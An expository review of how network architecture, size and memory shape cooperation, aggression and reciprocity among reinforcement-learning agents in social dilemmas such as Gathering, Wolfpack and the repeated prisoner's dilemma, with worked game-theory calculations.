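# How network architecture affects cooperation, communication and exploitation in multi-agent learning

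## Social dilemmas, learning agents and network architectures

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a way of training several computer programs, or agents, by trial and error in an environment they share. Researchers use it to build agents that play team games or direct traffic. They also use it to study cooperation, by letting agents learn in a game that rewards selfishness and observing whether they end up helping, ignoring or attacking one another. Each agent contains a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the agent's observations into actions. Training changes the weights but not the network's architecture, which consists of its layers, the connections between them, its memory and its size.

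Agents' behaviour in a social dilemma can depend on their network as well as on features of the game, such as scarce food. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) found that agents with larger networks were more aggressive in a game of gathering apples but more cooperative in a game of hunting in pairs. Programmers often choose a network for reasons unrelated to aggression. If the same game produces peaceful agents with one network and aggressive agents with another, the experiment may have revealed something about the game, about learners of a certain capacity, or only about one programmer's settings.

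### Social dilemmas

In the simplest social dilemma two players each choose, once, to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a social dilemma when these conditions hold:

- R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
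- R > S: cooperating together beats cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting is better by one point whatever the other player does, yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Players have two motives to defect: greed, because they can gain by exploiting a cooperator, and fear, because they lose by cooperating with a defector. Swapping the values of R and T gives the Stag Hunt, where greed disappears and the only reason left to defect is fear that the partner will. Swapping S and P instead gives Chicken, where fear disappears.

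In textbook social dilemmas, each player simply chooses whether to cooperate, but people who use a real pasture share it or crowd each other off it through long sequences of small acts, none of which is cooperative on its own. Leibo and colleagues therefore modelled the dilemma as a Markov game. At every step the world is in some state, each agent sees part of it, and all agents act at once. Their joint action determines the next state and everyone's rewards. An agent's long-term payoff is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. A higher discount factor γ makes an agent more patient. At 0.99, the default in these experiments, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its original value.

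In such a game, cooperation is a property of a whole policy, the rule by which an agent turns observations into actions, and it comes in degrees. Leibo and colleagues chose a measure for each game, such as how often an agent fires a beam that temporarily removes its rival, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. The researchers then paired trained cooperators and defectors in every combination and averaged the rewards each received to get R, P, S and T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these four values satisfy the inequalities.

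Because the payoffs here are measured from trained agents, the network can affect the apparent incentives as well as the agents' response to them. A network too weak to learn to aim the beam, for example, would make a poor defector. Its measured T would be low, and the same game might not qualify as a dilemma.

### Several agents learning at once

Wright and Horowitz (2019), in *Attentional Policies for Cross-Context Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual formal setup. A policy assigns a probability to each action given what the agent observes, and those probabilities depend on the weights θ. Learning is a search for the θ with the highest expected reward. The agent does not know in advance how the world works or what rewards it gives, so it has to find out by acting.

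Leibo and colleagues used deep Q-learning, a method in which the network estimates Q(s, a), the long-term payoff of taking action a in situation s. After each step the estimate moves towards what the agent has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new situation, max is the value of the best action available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent expected 2, received 1, and is now in a situation where the best action has an estimated value of 3. With γ = 0.99, the experience was worth 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, so the estimate rises by α × 1.97. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to keep exploring.

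With one learner in a fixed world, this process has a stable target. With several learners, the simplest approach is for each agent to treat the others as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows that this is exactly right only while the others keep their policies fixed. Once they learn too, each agent's target shifts as the others change, and its stored experience describes partners' old behaviour. An agent that discovers attacking gives its neighbour a reason to learn evasion or retaliation, which in turn changes the first agent's environment. Through this feedback, a small early difference between two networks may grow.

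### Four kinds of network

A *feedforward* network takes a fixed-length list of numbers and passes it through layers, each of which forms weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function. Leibo and colleagues' agents saw a window of 16 by 21 squares with three colour values per square, or 1,008 numbers in all. Two hidden layers of 32 units turned these into eight outputs, one per action. Such a network reacts easily to the present but carries nothing over from the previous step. As Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, it also assumes almost nothing about its input except the length. It therefore has to learn that a rival on the left and a rival on the right are the same sort of thing.

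A *convolutional* network takes a grid, usually an image, and slides small filters across it, using the same weights at every position. This lets it detect a pattern anywhere in the image after learning it in one place. It easily picks up local arrangements, such as a rival standing next to an apple, but needs several layers to relate distant parts of the image.

A *recurrent* network computes an output and a new internal state at each step from the current observation and its previous state. *On the Necessity of Metalearning* (2024) notes that recurrence reuses weights across time, as convolution does across space. In the LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, learned gates control what enters the state, what stays and what is output. The state has a limited size, so the network must compress its history, but it may lose little useful information in doing so. Garrido-Merchán gives the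 example of a sensor that reports which of two rooms holds an object and is right 85 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, one report of "left" makes the left room 85 per cent likely, and a second makes it 97 per cent. The agent needs to keep only the current odds. An agent judging whether its partner is trustworthy could work similarly.

*Attention* compares the items in a set, each represented as a list of numbers. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each item. It scores the match between one item's query and another's key, then uses a formula to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values. For two items, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. A transformer is a network built mainly from attention layers. It reads a whole sequence at once and can access distant items directly, whereas an LSTM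 depends on what its state has kept. A transformer has no built-in representation of order, so designers add position information when order matters.

Attention suits groups whose size changes. Wright and Horowitz trained controllers for vehicles where two roads merge, with cars constantly arriving and leaving. The standard central controller, a feedforward network, needed a fixed maximum number of vehicles, so it padded its input when there were fewer and left some uncontrolled when there were more. The attention-based policy summed over whichever vehicles were present.

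Designers often combine these parts, for instance using convolution to process the screen image and an LSTM after it to retain information over time. Each part brings an inductive bias, which is a preference for some solutions over others that fit the learner's experience equally well. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. As *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts, he showed in 1980 that a learner without any such preference can only memorise. For example, if an agent has met only one attacker, always near the river, then "avoid the river", "avoid that agent" and "avoid everyone" all fit its experience, and which one it learns depends on its inductive bias.

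### How architecture could change social behaviour

An architecture can make some policies impossible. For example, an agent that neither remembers nor sees its partner's last move cannot play tit-for-tat, which copies that move. Garrido-Merchán notes that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a policy without memory can sustain only mutual defection, while a single bit of memory makes cooperation sustainable. A study that compares a recurrent agent with a feedforward one on this game therefore compares the policies the two can represent, regardless of what it reports about their learning rules. The input matters as much as the network, because a feedforward network that receives the partner's last move can play tit-for-tat.

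Training reaches some of the policies a network *can* represent much more easily than others. Part of this bias exists before training. *Neural Redshift* (Teney and Hartmann, 2024) examined the functions that networks compute when their weights are drawn at random. Even in plain feedforward networks, some levels of complexity were far more common than others. The familiar bias towards simple functions depended on particular components, such as the nonlinear function between layers, and other designs could favour complex functions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) adds that this bias works well on average but suits some real tasks poorly. Its effect on social behaviour depends on which behaviour is simpler. A simplicity bias favours peace if peace means ignoring a rival and aggression means tracking and hitting it, but it works against cooperation if cooperating requires two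 agents to time their movements together.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the architecture itself. Bencomo and colleagues took 430 models, covering all four kinds of network, and used an outer round of training to tune their starting weights for fast learning. For comparison, they trained the same architectures from random weights. In one task, the networks had to infer a rule from ten examples. From random weights, average accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 77.5 to 85.9 per cent, depending on the network and the data format. From tuned weights, it ranged from 93.5 to 94.7 per cent after a single step, so the spread shrank from 8.4 percentage points to 1.2. But on a modular arithmetic task with image inputs, tuned transformers still made far larger errors than tuned LSTMs, and every architecture did badly on problems far from those used in the tuning. None of these tasks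 involved other agents, but in multi-agent studies too, an apparent effect of architecture may depend on starting from random weights.

There is also the matter of what a single update does. A lookup table has a separate entry for every situation, so correcting one leaves the rest untouched. In a network the same weights serve many situations, and a correction spreads. For a small step, and a network with one output f, the change is approximately

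change in f(x) ≈ −η · K(x, u) · (slope of the error at u)

where u is the situation the agent has just learned from, x is any other situation, and η is the step size. K(x, u) multiplies each weight's influence on the output at x by its influence at u, and adds up the products. Theorists know it as the neural tangent kernel. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) interprets it as a measure of similarity specific to the model, and *Collective variables of neural networks* (2024) uses it to express how architecture affects the course of training. For the lookup table, K is zero between any two different situations. For a convolutional network it can be large between two scenes that contain the same pattern in different places.

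If a partner attacks an agent once, in one corner of the map, the agent may become wary of that corner, of that partner, or of everybody, depending on K. Its partners must then learn to adapt to its changed behavior. Two networks that can both represent trust, and both learn it easily in calm conditions, could still behave differently after the first betrayal. This last step is an extrapolation, since the kernel describes one network's response to one update, not a society of learners.

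### Dispositions and single acts

Calling an agent aggressive means more than saying that it attacked. Philosophers say that a glass is fragile because of what it would do if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects cases in which an object's behaviour does not match its disposition. Packing material can keep a fragile glass from breaking, which masks its fragility. A tough styrofoam dish can look fragile if a bystander who hates the sound of styrofoam tears up any dish that makes it.

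A learning agent's behavior can be misleading about what it has learned. An agent that attacks whenever food runs short looks peaceful on a map full of food. Random actions can also make an agent look more aggressive than it is. Late in training, Leibo and colleagues' agents still chose one action in ten at random, and firing the beam was one of eight actions, so even an agent with no use for the beam would have fired it about once in eighty steps.

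A social disposition is a stable tendency in how an agent treats others, and measuring one takes many partners and situations. The tendency can be stable even if the agent's behaviour varies between situations. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), which deals with the personalities of chatbots, borrows from psychology the view that a stable personality appears in consistent responses to particular situations. For example, an agent that practises reciprocity treats cooperators and defectors very differently, and that difference is its disposition. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) likewise treats a disposition as something to infer from patterns of behaviour across contexts and interaction histories, without assuming anything about inner experience. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) stresses that when behaviour involves chance, a single response is only one draw from a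 distribution.

An agent's score in a training run is a poor measure of what it can guarantee against a strong opponent, because the score also depends on how well its training opponent plays. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a small zero-sum game in which an agent earns 6.71 against a particular opponent. Even the best possible policy in that agent's position could guarantee only 4.74 against an opponent that played well. The agent earned the extra 1.97 because its original opponent made mistakes.

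Studies also need to separate an agent's ability from its tendencies, because an agent that never attacks may be peaceable or may be unable to aim. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, for which they wrote test items in ten contexts for each of 28 tendencies. They treat cooperativeness (a preference for joint outcomes) and competitiveness (a preference for relative advantage) as separate scales, so an agent can be high on both, as a good team player is, or low on both. A new network that lowers the rate of attack therefore does not necessarily raise cooperation.

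### Robust results and artifacts

Scientists often criticize results as "artifacts", but they use the word loosely. Philosophers of science have no standard definition, as the researcher Dan-Cohen learned by asking a reading group at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU, *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result*). *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) offers a usable definition for simulations. Every model contains core assumptions, which its makers think matter to its purpose, and accessory assumptions, which they add because the program will not run without them. An artifact is a significant result that comes from an accessory assumption the makers wrongly thought harmless. In the paper's example, a simulated society on a grid of square cells produces a striking result that disappears when the cells become hexagons. The program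 has no bug, but its makers have misunderstood which part of it produced the result.

Research on cooperation often treats the network as incidental. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), a study of agents that reward one another for cooperating, describes its networks in an appendix. The researchers tried layers of 32, 64 and 128 units and depths of one to three layers, and tuned the choice for performance and computing cost. Significantly deeper networks did worse, and the choice between two common nonlinear functions made no significant difference. Such tuning is standard good practice, but it does not test whether the conclusions about cooperation would hold with a different network.

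A result is robust to architecture if the same social behaviour appears when the network changes but the game and rewards stay the same. A claim of robustness should state the range it covers. A finding that holds from 32 to 128 units is robust to width within those limits, but might not hold for agents with memory. A result that depends on the network is not always an artifact. Leibo and colleagues deliberately varied the number of hidden units and suggested interpreting it as the agents' cognitive capacity, which makes the network part of the theory and its effect a finding. If they had fixed the size without considering its effect and attributed the aggression to the apples alone, the same behaviour would have been an artifact.

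## Network size and the difficulty of cooperating or defecting

Most of what is known about network size and aggression comes from one experiment that Leibo and colleagues ran at DeepMind in 2017. They built two games, Gathering and Wolfpack, trained the same kind of agent on both, and then changed the agents' networks.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents move around a small map and collect apples worth one point each. A new apple appears some time after an agent takes the old one. Either agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a while. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit, so the only reason to shoot is to collect apples alone until the rival returns. Apples are scarcer when the game is set to regrow them more slowly, and shooting is more worthwhile when it is set to keep the rival out for longer.

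Aggression was measured as the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play. After 40 million steps of training (40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps), agents shot more often when apples were scarcer or absences longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the shooting rate, it nearly always increased it.

Most versions of Gathering that qualified as social dilemmas had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which agents have both greed and fear as motives to attack. Greed is a motive because an agent without a rival gets all the apples. Fear is a motive because a peaceful agent facing an aggressor never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressors each get some by taking turns knocking each other out.

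In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both are there because a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers. The measure of defection is two minus the average number of wolves per capture, so it is 0 for a pair that always hunts together and 1 for a pair that never does. Agents learned to cooperate in two ways. Some met up first and then hunted, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner. Depending on the radius and the bonus for a joint capture, the payoffs matched the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt.

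The agents in both games were independent deep Q-learners, each with its own network. The default network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, has about 33,600 weights. About 96 per cent are in the first layer, which takes the image as input, so widening the network mainly adds capacity to recognise what is in the image.

### What changed the agents' behaviour

Leibo and colleagues varied three properties of the agents, comparing the resulting behaviour across a range of apple supplies or hunting bonuses.

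| Change to the agents | Shooting in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on future rewards | More | More |
| More stored experience | Less | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

Patience probably encourages shooting in Gathering because the benefit comes later. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away is worth 0.78 of an apple now. With a factor of 0.9 it is worth only 0.07, so an impatient agent has little reason to spend time shooting its rival. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents stayed peaceful, because they could not pick apples as fast as they grew back. Leibo and colleagues do not explain the effect in Wolfpack, which is more puzzling because waiting beside the prey for a partner would seem to require patience.

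Theorists more often find that patience helps cooperation. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), for example, derives conditions under which self-interested learners move towards cooperation if they value the future over short-term temptation. The two results are compatible because the effect of patience depends on the later rewards available, which in Gathering include the gains from an attack.

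Each agent learned from a store of either 100,000 past moments (about 100 episodes of play) or a million. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the larger store gives an agent more experience of the other agent, which in Gathering helps with dodging more than with aiming, and in Wolfpack gives the wolves more chance to learn to coordinate.

Only network size had opposite effects in the two games. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each act is to carry out, with extra capacity favouring the harder one. In Gathering, a peaceful agent has to find apples and can almost ignore its rival. To attack, it must also find the rival, line up with it and hit it twice while it moves. That requires a more complicated rule for turning images into actions, which a small network is less able to learn, so it stays peaceful by default. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder, so a small network defects by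 default. A lone hunter needs to track only the prey, while a pack hunter must also track its partner and may have to hold back until the partner is close enough.

The explanation requires only that aiming be harder than gathering peacefully, not that peaceful gathering be trivial. Leibo and colleagues note that perfectly efficient gatherers would also need to coordinate so that they do not both run for the same apple. If the explanation is right, a table of payoffs omits an important factor, which is how difficult it is to cooperate or defect. Gathering and Wolfpack can both have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and a theorist who saw only those payoffs would expect a change of network to affect both games in the same way.

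News coverage left out some of this. Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful* reported that more intelligent networks turn aggressive sooner when aggression is rewarded. This describes Gathering fairly if the number of hidden units measures intelligence, which is doubtful. In Wolfpack, larger networks made agents cooperate more.

### Problems with the explanation

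Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary on DeepMind's website, report that agents with the larger network were more aggressive however scarce the apples were. The paper's evidence is a set of curves, and its text gives no figure for the size of the effect or for its variation between training runs. The comparison covers only two network sizes, so it cannot show whether aggression rises steadily with capacity, jumps at some threshold, or peaks and then falls.

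The larger network may simply have learned faster. This is plausible because the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that, in scaling studies of board games, larger networks learn more from the same amount of experience. Training in Gathering mostly increased the rate of fire, so a faster learner would look more aggressive after the same amount of training, even if the smaller network would eventually catch up.

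Another problem is that both measures mix an agent's tendencies with its skill. In Wolfpack, a lone capture may be a selfish choice or a failed attempt to meet the other wolf. In Gathering, the measure is the number of shots fired, whether or not they hit, divided by the time both agents are present. Suppose two agents each fire 50 shots in separate 1,000-step episodes. One aims badly, so its rival is present for 800 steps and its score is 0.06. The other aims well, so its rival is present for only 400 steps and its score is 0.13. If the count includes shots fired while the rival is away, as the paper's description suggests, better aim alone can double an agent's measured aggression.

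It is also unclear whether a small network cannot represent the harder act or just rarely discovers it. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing this in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, although they made the hunt harder and did not vary the size of the network. Two agents share a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Catching the stag together earns each agent 25 points, a plant earns 2, and an agent that touches the stag alone loses 1. In some versions the stag walks towards the nearest agent, which makes it easy to catch, and in others it wanders at random.

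In three of the four versions with a wandering stag, the agents gave up hunting and almost always foraged. They earned about 4 points between them, when a joint hunt would have earned 50. Training for twelve times as long and trying other training settings did not help. But when Yasir and colleagues first trained agents with no reward for plants and then restored the reward, the agents kept hunting some of the time. In one version, paired agents trained this way averaged about 15 points each, compared with 2 each for paired foragers. The networks were therefore able to represent hunting from the start. The small networks in Wolfpack may also have had enough capacity to cooperate but failed to discover how.

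This evidence is also ambiguous, because a wandering stag makes hunting riskier as well as harder. A hunter loses a point if its partner fails to arrive. In the fourth version with a wandering stag, agents learned to hunt even though the stag's starting place was random too, so randomness is evidently only a rough guide to difficulty.

### An experiment that would test it

A proper test would vary network size separately from the difficulty of cooperating or defecting. Size is easier to vary. Researchers could train networks of perhaps seven widths, from 4 to 256 units, with twenty runs of each, until behaviour stopped changing. This would show how behaviour changes with size and whether small networks eventually match large ones.

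Experimenters could vary the difficulty of Gathering by changing the beam. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, gave their agents a beam five squares wide that removes a rival with a single hit. Such a beam needs hardly any aiming, so if Leibo and colleagues are right, the gap between small and large networks should shrink. But an easier beam also makes shooting more profitable, so the experimenters would have to shorten the rival's absence until the measured payoffs matched those of the original game. In Wolfpack, they could signal to each wolf when its partner is within the capture radius. This would make pack hunting easier without changing the rewards, so wolves with small networks should hunt alone less often. In both games, they should record skill directly, for instance as hits per shot.

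Separating the effect of network capacity from the difficulty of discovering cooperation requires starting with agents that already cooperate. *After Cooperation Is Learned* (Hao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) did this and recorded how long cooperation survived further training. It kept network size fixed and varied the path of the training signal. In the main experiments, when errors in the network's reward predictions could alter layers it also used to choose actions, cooperation became more fragile as rewards were scaled up. Blocking that path made cooperation much more durable. With other training settings, cooperation survived in every condition or failed even in agents that made no such predictions, so the effect is far from universal.

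The same approach would work for size. Networks of different sizes cannot start from identical weights, but they can all learn to imitate one scripted player, as Hao and colleagues' agents did in preparation for one game. Suppose the scripted player is a skilled attacker in Gathering. If a small network cannot imitate it, the network lacks capacity. If it can, and keeps attacking when it goes back to learning from reward, then the peaceful small agents of 2017 had probably never discovered how to attack. If it imitates the attacker well but gradually stops attacking, the result would be harder for Leibo and colleagues to explain, because the network would already have shown that it can attack.

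### Later comparisons of network size

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, replicated the size result, or tested more network sizes in either game. A few other studies compare network sizes in social dilemmas, mostly in passing.

Perolat and colleagues, whose group overlapped with the original one, mixed agents with small and large networks in a population that harvests apples from a commons. The small network had one hidden layer of 5 units and the large one had two of 32, so depth and width changed together. An appendix includes a diagram of what each type earned as the mix changed, without discussion, but readers can't tell from earnings which type shot more.

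The commons game shows that greater skill can harm a group without any aggression. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. As agents learned to harvest efficiently, they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. The harvest recovered after they learned to shoot one another, because fewer of them were picking at any one time. A larger network might therefore do damage in this game by making agents better at picking apples, without making them more aggressive.

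In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) compared network sizes to choose one for their experiments. Populations of five agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and after each round agents could give up some reward to punish their partner. Each agent used separate networks for playing and punishing, each with a single hidden layer. They repeated every experiment twenty times. The confidence interval around the final rate of cooperation was much wider with 64 hidden units than with 128, so they chose 128 for its more consistent results.

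This result concerns variation between runs more than a tendency to cooperate, and the difficulty of the actions can hardly explain it. Cooperating and defecting are each a single output, so they are equally easy to carry out. The playing network receives only two numbers, the last moves of the agent and its partner, which makes four possible situations. A table with eight entries could hold the whole policy, and even the 64-unit network has 322 weights. Both networks had more capacity than they needed, so the difference probably arose during training. It still matters to anyone who trains a single population, because the outcome is harder to predict with 64 units.

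Scaling studies have mostly measured how well agents play. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* describes work by Neumann and Gros on the board games Connect Four and Pentago. Playing strength grew roughly as network size to the power 0.88, so doubling the network multiplied strength by about 1.8. But in these games one player's win is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate.

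Recent studies of language models in social dilemmas have had mixed results. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) cites GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, in which smaller models often exhausted a shared resource by taking too much. In its own experiments, models trained to reason at length cooperated less, so greater ability did not reliably bring more cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), four leading Anthropic models cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's two newest small models between 1.5 and 6.3 per cent. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size did. Companies train their models on different data and towards different behaviour, so comparing models from different companies reveals little about the effect of size alone. Defecting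 also takes a language model no more skill than cooperating, because it only has to name a move.

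## Memory and the ability to reciprocate

Cooperating and defecting are equally easy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but reciprocating requires a record of what the partner did, either in the network's internal state or in the agent's observations.

### Why an agent without memory cannot reciprocate

In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, an agent gains 2 points whenever its partner cooperates and loses 1 point whenever it cooperates itself.

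An agent with no information about earlier rounds cannot tell one round from another, so its whole policy is a single number, its probability of cooperating. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* states that players without memory can use only unconditional strategies. The agent may be generous or selfish, but a partner loses 1 point each time it cooperates with such an agent and gets nothing in return, even if the partner has a perfect memory. If two agents without memory each learn to increase their own reward, they can settle only on mutual defection.

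Now suppose the agent sees its partner's last move. It cooperates with probability *a* if the partner cooperated and with probability *b* if the partner defected. A partner that cooperates pays 1 point now and raises the agent's chance of cooperating in the next round by *a* − *b*, which is worth 2(*a* − *b*) points one round later. With discount factor γ, the partner gains by cooperating if

2γ(*a* − *b*) > 1

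For tit-for-tat, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so a selfish partner does better by cooperating once γ exceeds one half. For an agent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time after cooperation and 60 per cent of the time after defection, the left-hand side never exceeds 0.6. This agent also reciprocates a little, but a selfish partner will defect against it, however patient the partner is.

In games played on a map, the current scene sometimes contains traces of past actions. A stripped patch in Perolat and colleagues' commons shows that somebody harvested too much, though not who. The game Coins, used in Lerer and Peysakhovich's *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2018), leaves no such trace. Two players, each assigned a colour, collect coins of both colours on a five-by-five board. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is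 the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Taken coins disappear, so an agent that sees only the current board cannot tell whether its partner has been taking coins of its colour. Lerer and Peysakhovich conclude that such agents cannot maintain cooperation.

### How patient the players must be

Tit-for-tat forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again. A harsher strategy, grim trigger, cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for ever. A partner that always cooperates with it earns R every round, or R/(1 − γ) in total. A partner that defects earns T once and at best P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

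R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives R ≥ (1 − γ)T + γP, and rearranging gives

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the game above, this is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0), or one half. At γ = 0.4, steady cooperation is worth 1.67 points and defection 2. At 0.5, both are worth 2, and at 0.6, cooperation is worth 2.5 and defection still 2.

Garrido-Merchán derives the same condition and concludes that if a game's threshold is one half, an experimenter who finds defection at a discount factor of 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured the threshold but learned nothing about the learning algorithm.

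Milder punishments can require more patience to sustain cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning T and S in turn. In Garrido-Merchán's example game, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, alternating is worth 7.81 points at γ = 0.6, more than the 7.5 from steady cooperation. The strategy win-stay lose-shift repeats its move after earning T or R and switches after earning P or S. It punishes a lone defection for only one round, which is too little to deter defection in either game.

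| Strategy | Condition for a partner to cooperate | T=2, R=1, P=0, S=−1 | T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat | The above, and γ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | γ ≥ (T−R)/(R−P) | 1, so never | 1, so never |

All three strategies need only one round of memory, so memory alone is not enough. An agent must also use it to punish hard enough for the discount factor the experimenter has chosen.

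### Memory in the network or in the input

A feedforward network can use only the information about the past that its input contains. If the input is just the partner's last move, the network can play tit-for-tat but not grim trigger, because once the partner returns to cooperating, nothing in the input shows that it ever defected. If the input also includes the network's own last move, the network can play grim trigger by cooperating after mutual cooperation and defecting after anything else. Once it has defected, it keeps defecting even if the partner returns to cooperating, because its own last move was a defection.

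Lerer and Peysakhovich kept the memory outside the networks, in a separate program. They trained one pair of policies to maximise the two players' combined reward, which produced cooperation, and another pair selfishly, which produced defection. The program switched between the two. At each step it estimated how much the partner had gained by departing from the cooperative policy, and added this to a running total. When the total passed a threshold, the agent played the defecting policy for long enough to cancel the gain, then returned to cooperating. The program stored only the running total and the number of punishment steps left. The networks were convolutional, without recurrence. For a second game, based on the video game Pong, Lerer and Peysakhovich removed the LSTM layer from the standard design because they found it unnecessary.

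In Coins, two of these switching agents earned 63 points each, compared with 68 for two pure cooperators and 2 for two defectors. A partner earned 65 points by cooperating with a switching agent and 32 by defecting. Against a pure cooperator, it would have earned 68 by cooperating and 109 by defecting. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish agent against the switching agent, it learned to cooperate.

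They also tested a version of grim trigger that counted any departure from the expected action as a defection. It had enough memory to reciprocate, but when paired with itself it earned 2 points, no better than pure defection, because it punished harmless differences in how agents walked to a coin.

In experiments that compare architectures, readers therefore cannot tell from the labels "recurrent" and "feedforward" how much of the past each agent can use. Garrido-Merchán argues that such comparisons test the available policies, not the learning rules. The argument rests on the folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games. If players are patient enough and see each other's past moves, nearly any pair of payoffs can be stable, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the other could force on it. In the example game, the stable outcomes include 3 points each per round, but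 also about 4.3 for one player and 1.01 for the other. A reported cooperation rate therefore depends at least as much on the architecture, the discount factor and whether the agents share a source of randomness as on the algorithm.

The argument is decisive when only the recurrent agent can access past moves. It is weaker when the feedforward agent receives a window of recent moves, because both agents can then represent tit-for-tat and grim trigger. If one still cooperates more, the difference comes either from how they learn or from strategies that need a longer history than the window provides. A fair comparison would give both agents access to the same past moves.

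### Memory does not remove mutual defection

An agent with memory can ignore it. If its partner always defects, its best response is to always defect, however much it remembers. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore stress that memory makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee that training will produce it.

Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, examines which strategies are stable when players take turns learning the best reply to each other. Of the 16 deterministic strategies that use one round of memory, only three can be the best reply to themselves after every possible history: grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and always defecting. Tit-for-tat is not among them. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating for ever, and a sufficiently patient player would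 do better to let the mistake pass. With two rounds of memory there are 65,536 deterministic strategies, and some of the new ones are stable. But Ueda proves that every pair of strategies that is stable with shorter memory remains stable with longer memory, including mutual defection.

Learning agents often end up in mutual defection even when cooperation could be sustained. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a memory of only the previous round's moves. They made conditions favourable to cooperation, starting every game as if both players had just cooperated and continuing after each round with probability 0.95. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection 0, so grim trigger could sustain cooperation for any temptation payoff up to 20. The agents adjusted their probabilities of cooperating by policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely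 when they lead to higher reward. They cooperated reliably only when the temptation payoff was below 1, where the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma because defecting against a cooperator pays less than cooperating.

The inequality 2γ(*a* − *b*) > 1 suggests why. At the start of training, an agent's moves hardly depend on its partner's, so *a* − *b* is close to zero and defecting earns almost a full point more than cooperating. With γ = 0.99, cooperating earns more only when *a* − *b* exceeds 0.505, about half its value under tit-for-tat. Each agent has a reason to reciprocate only if its partner responds to reciprocity, and both have usually learned to defect long before either does.

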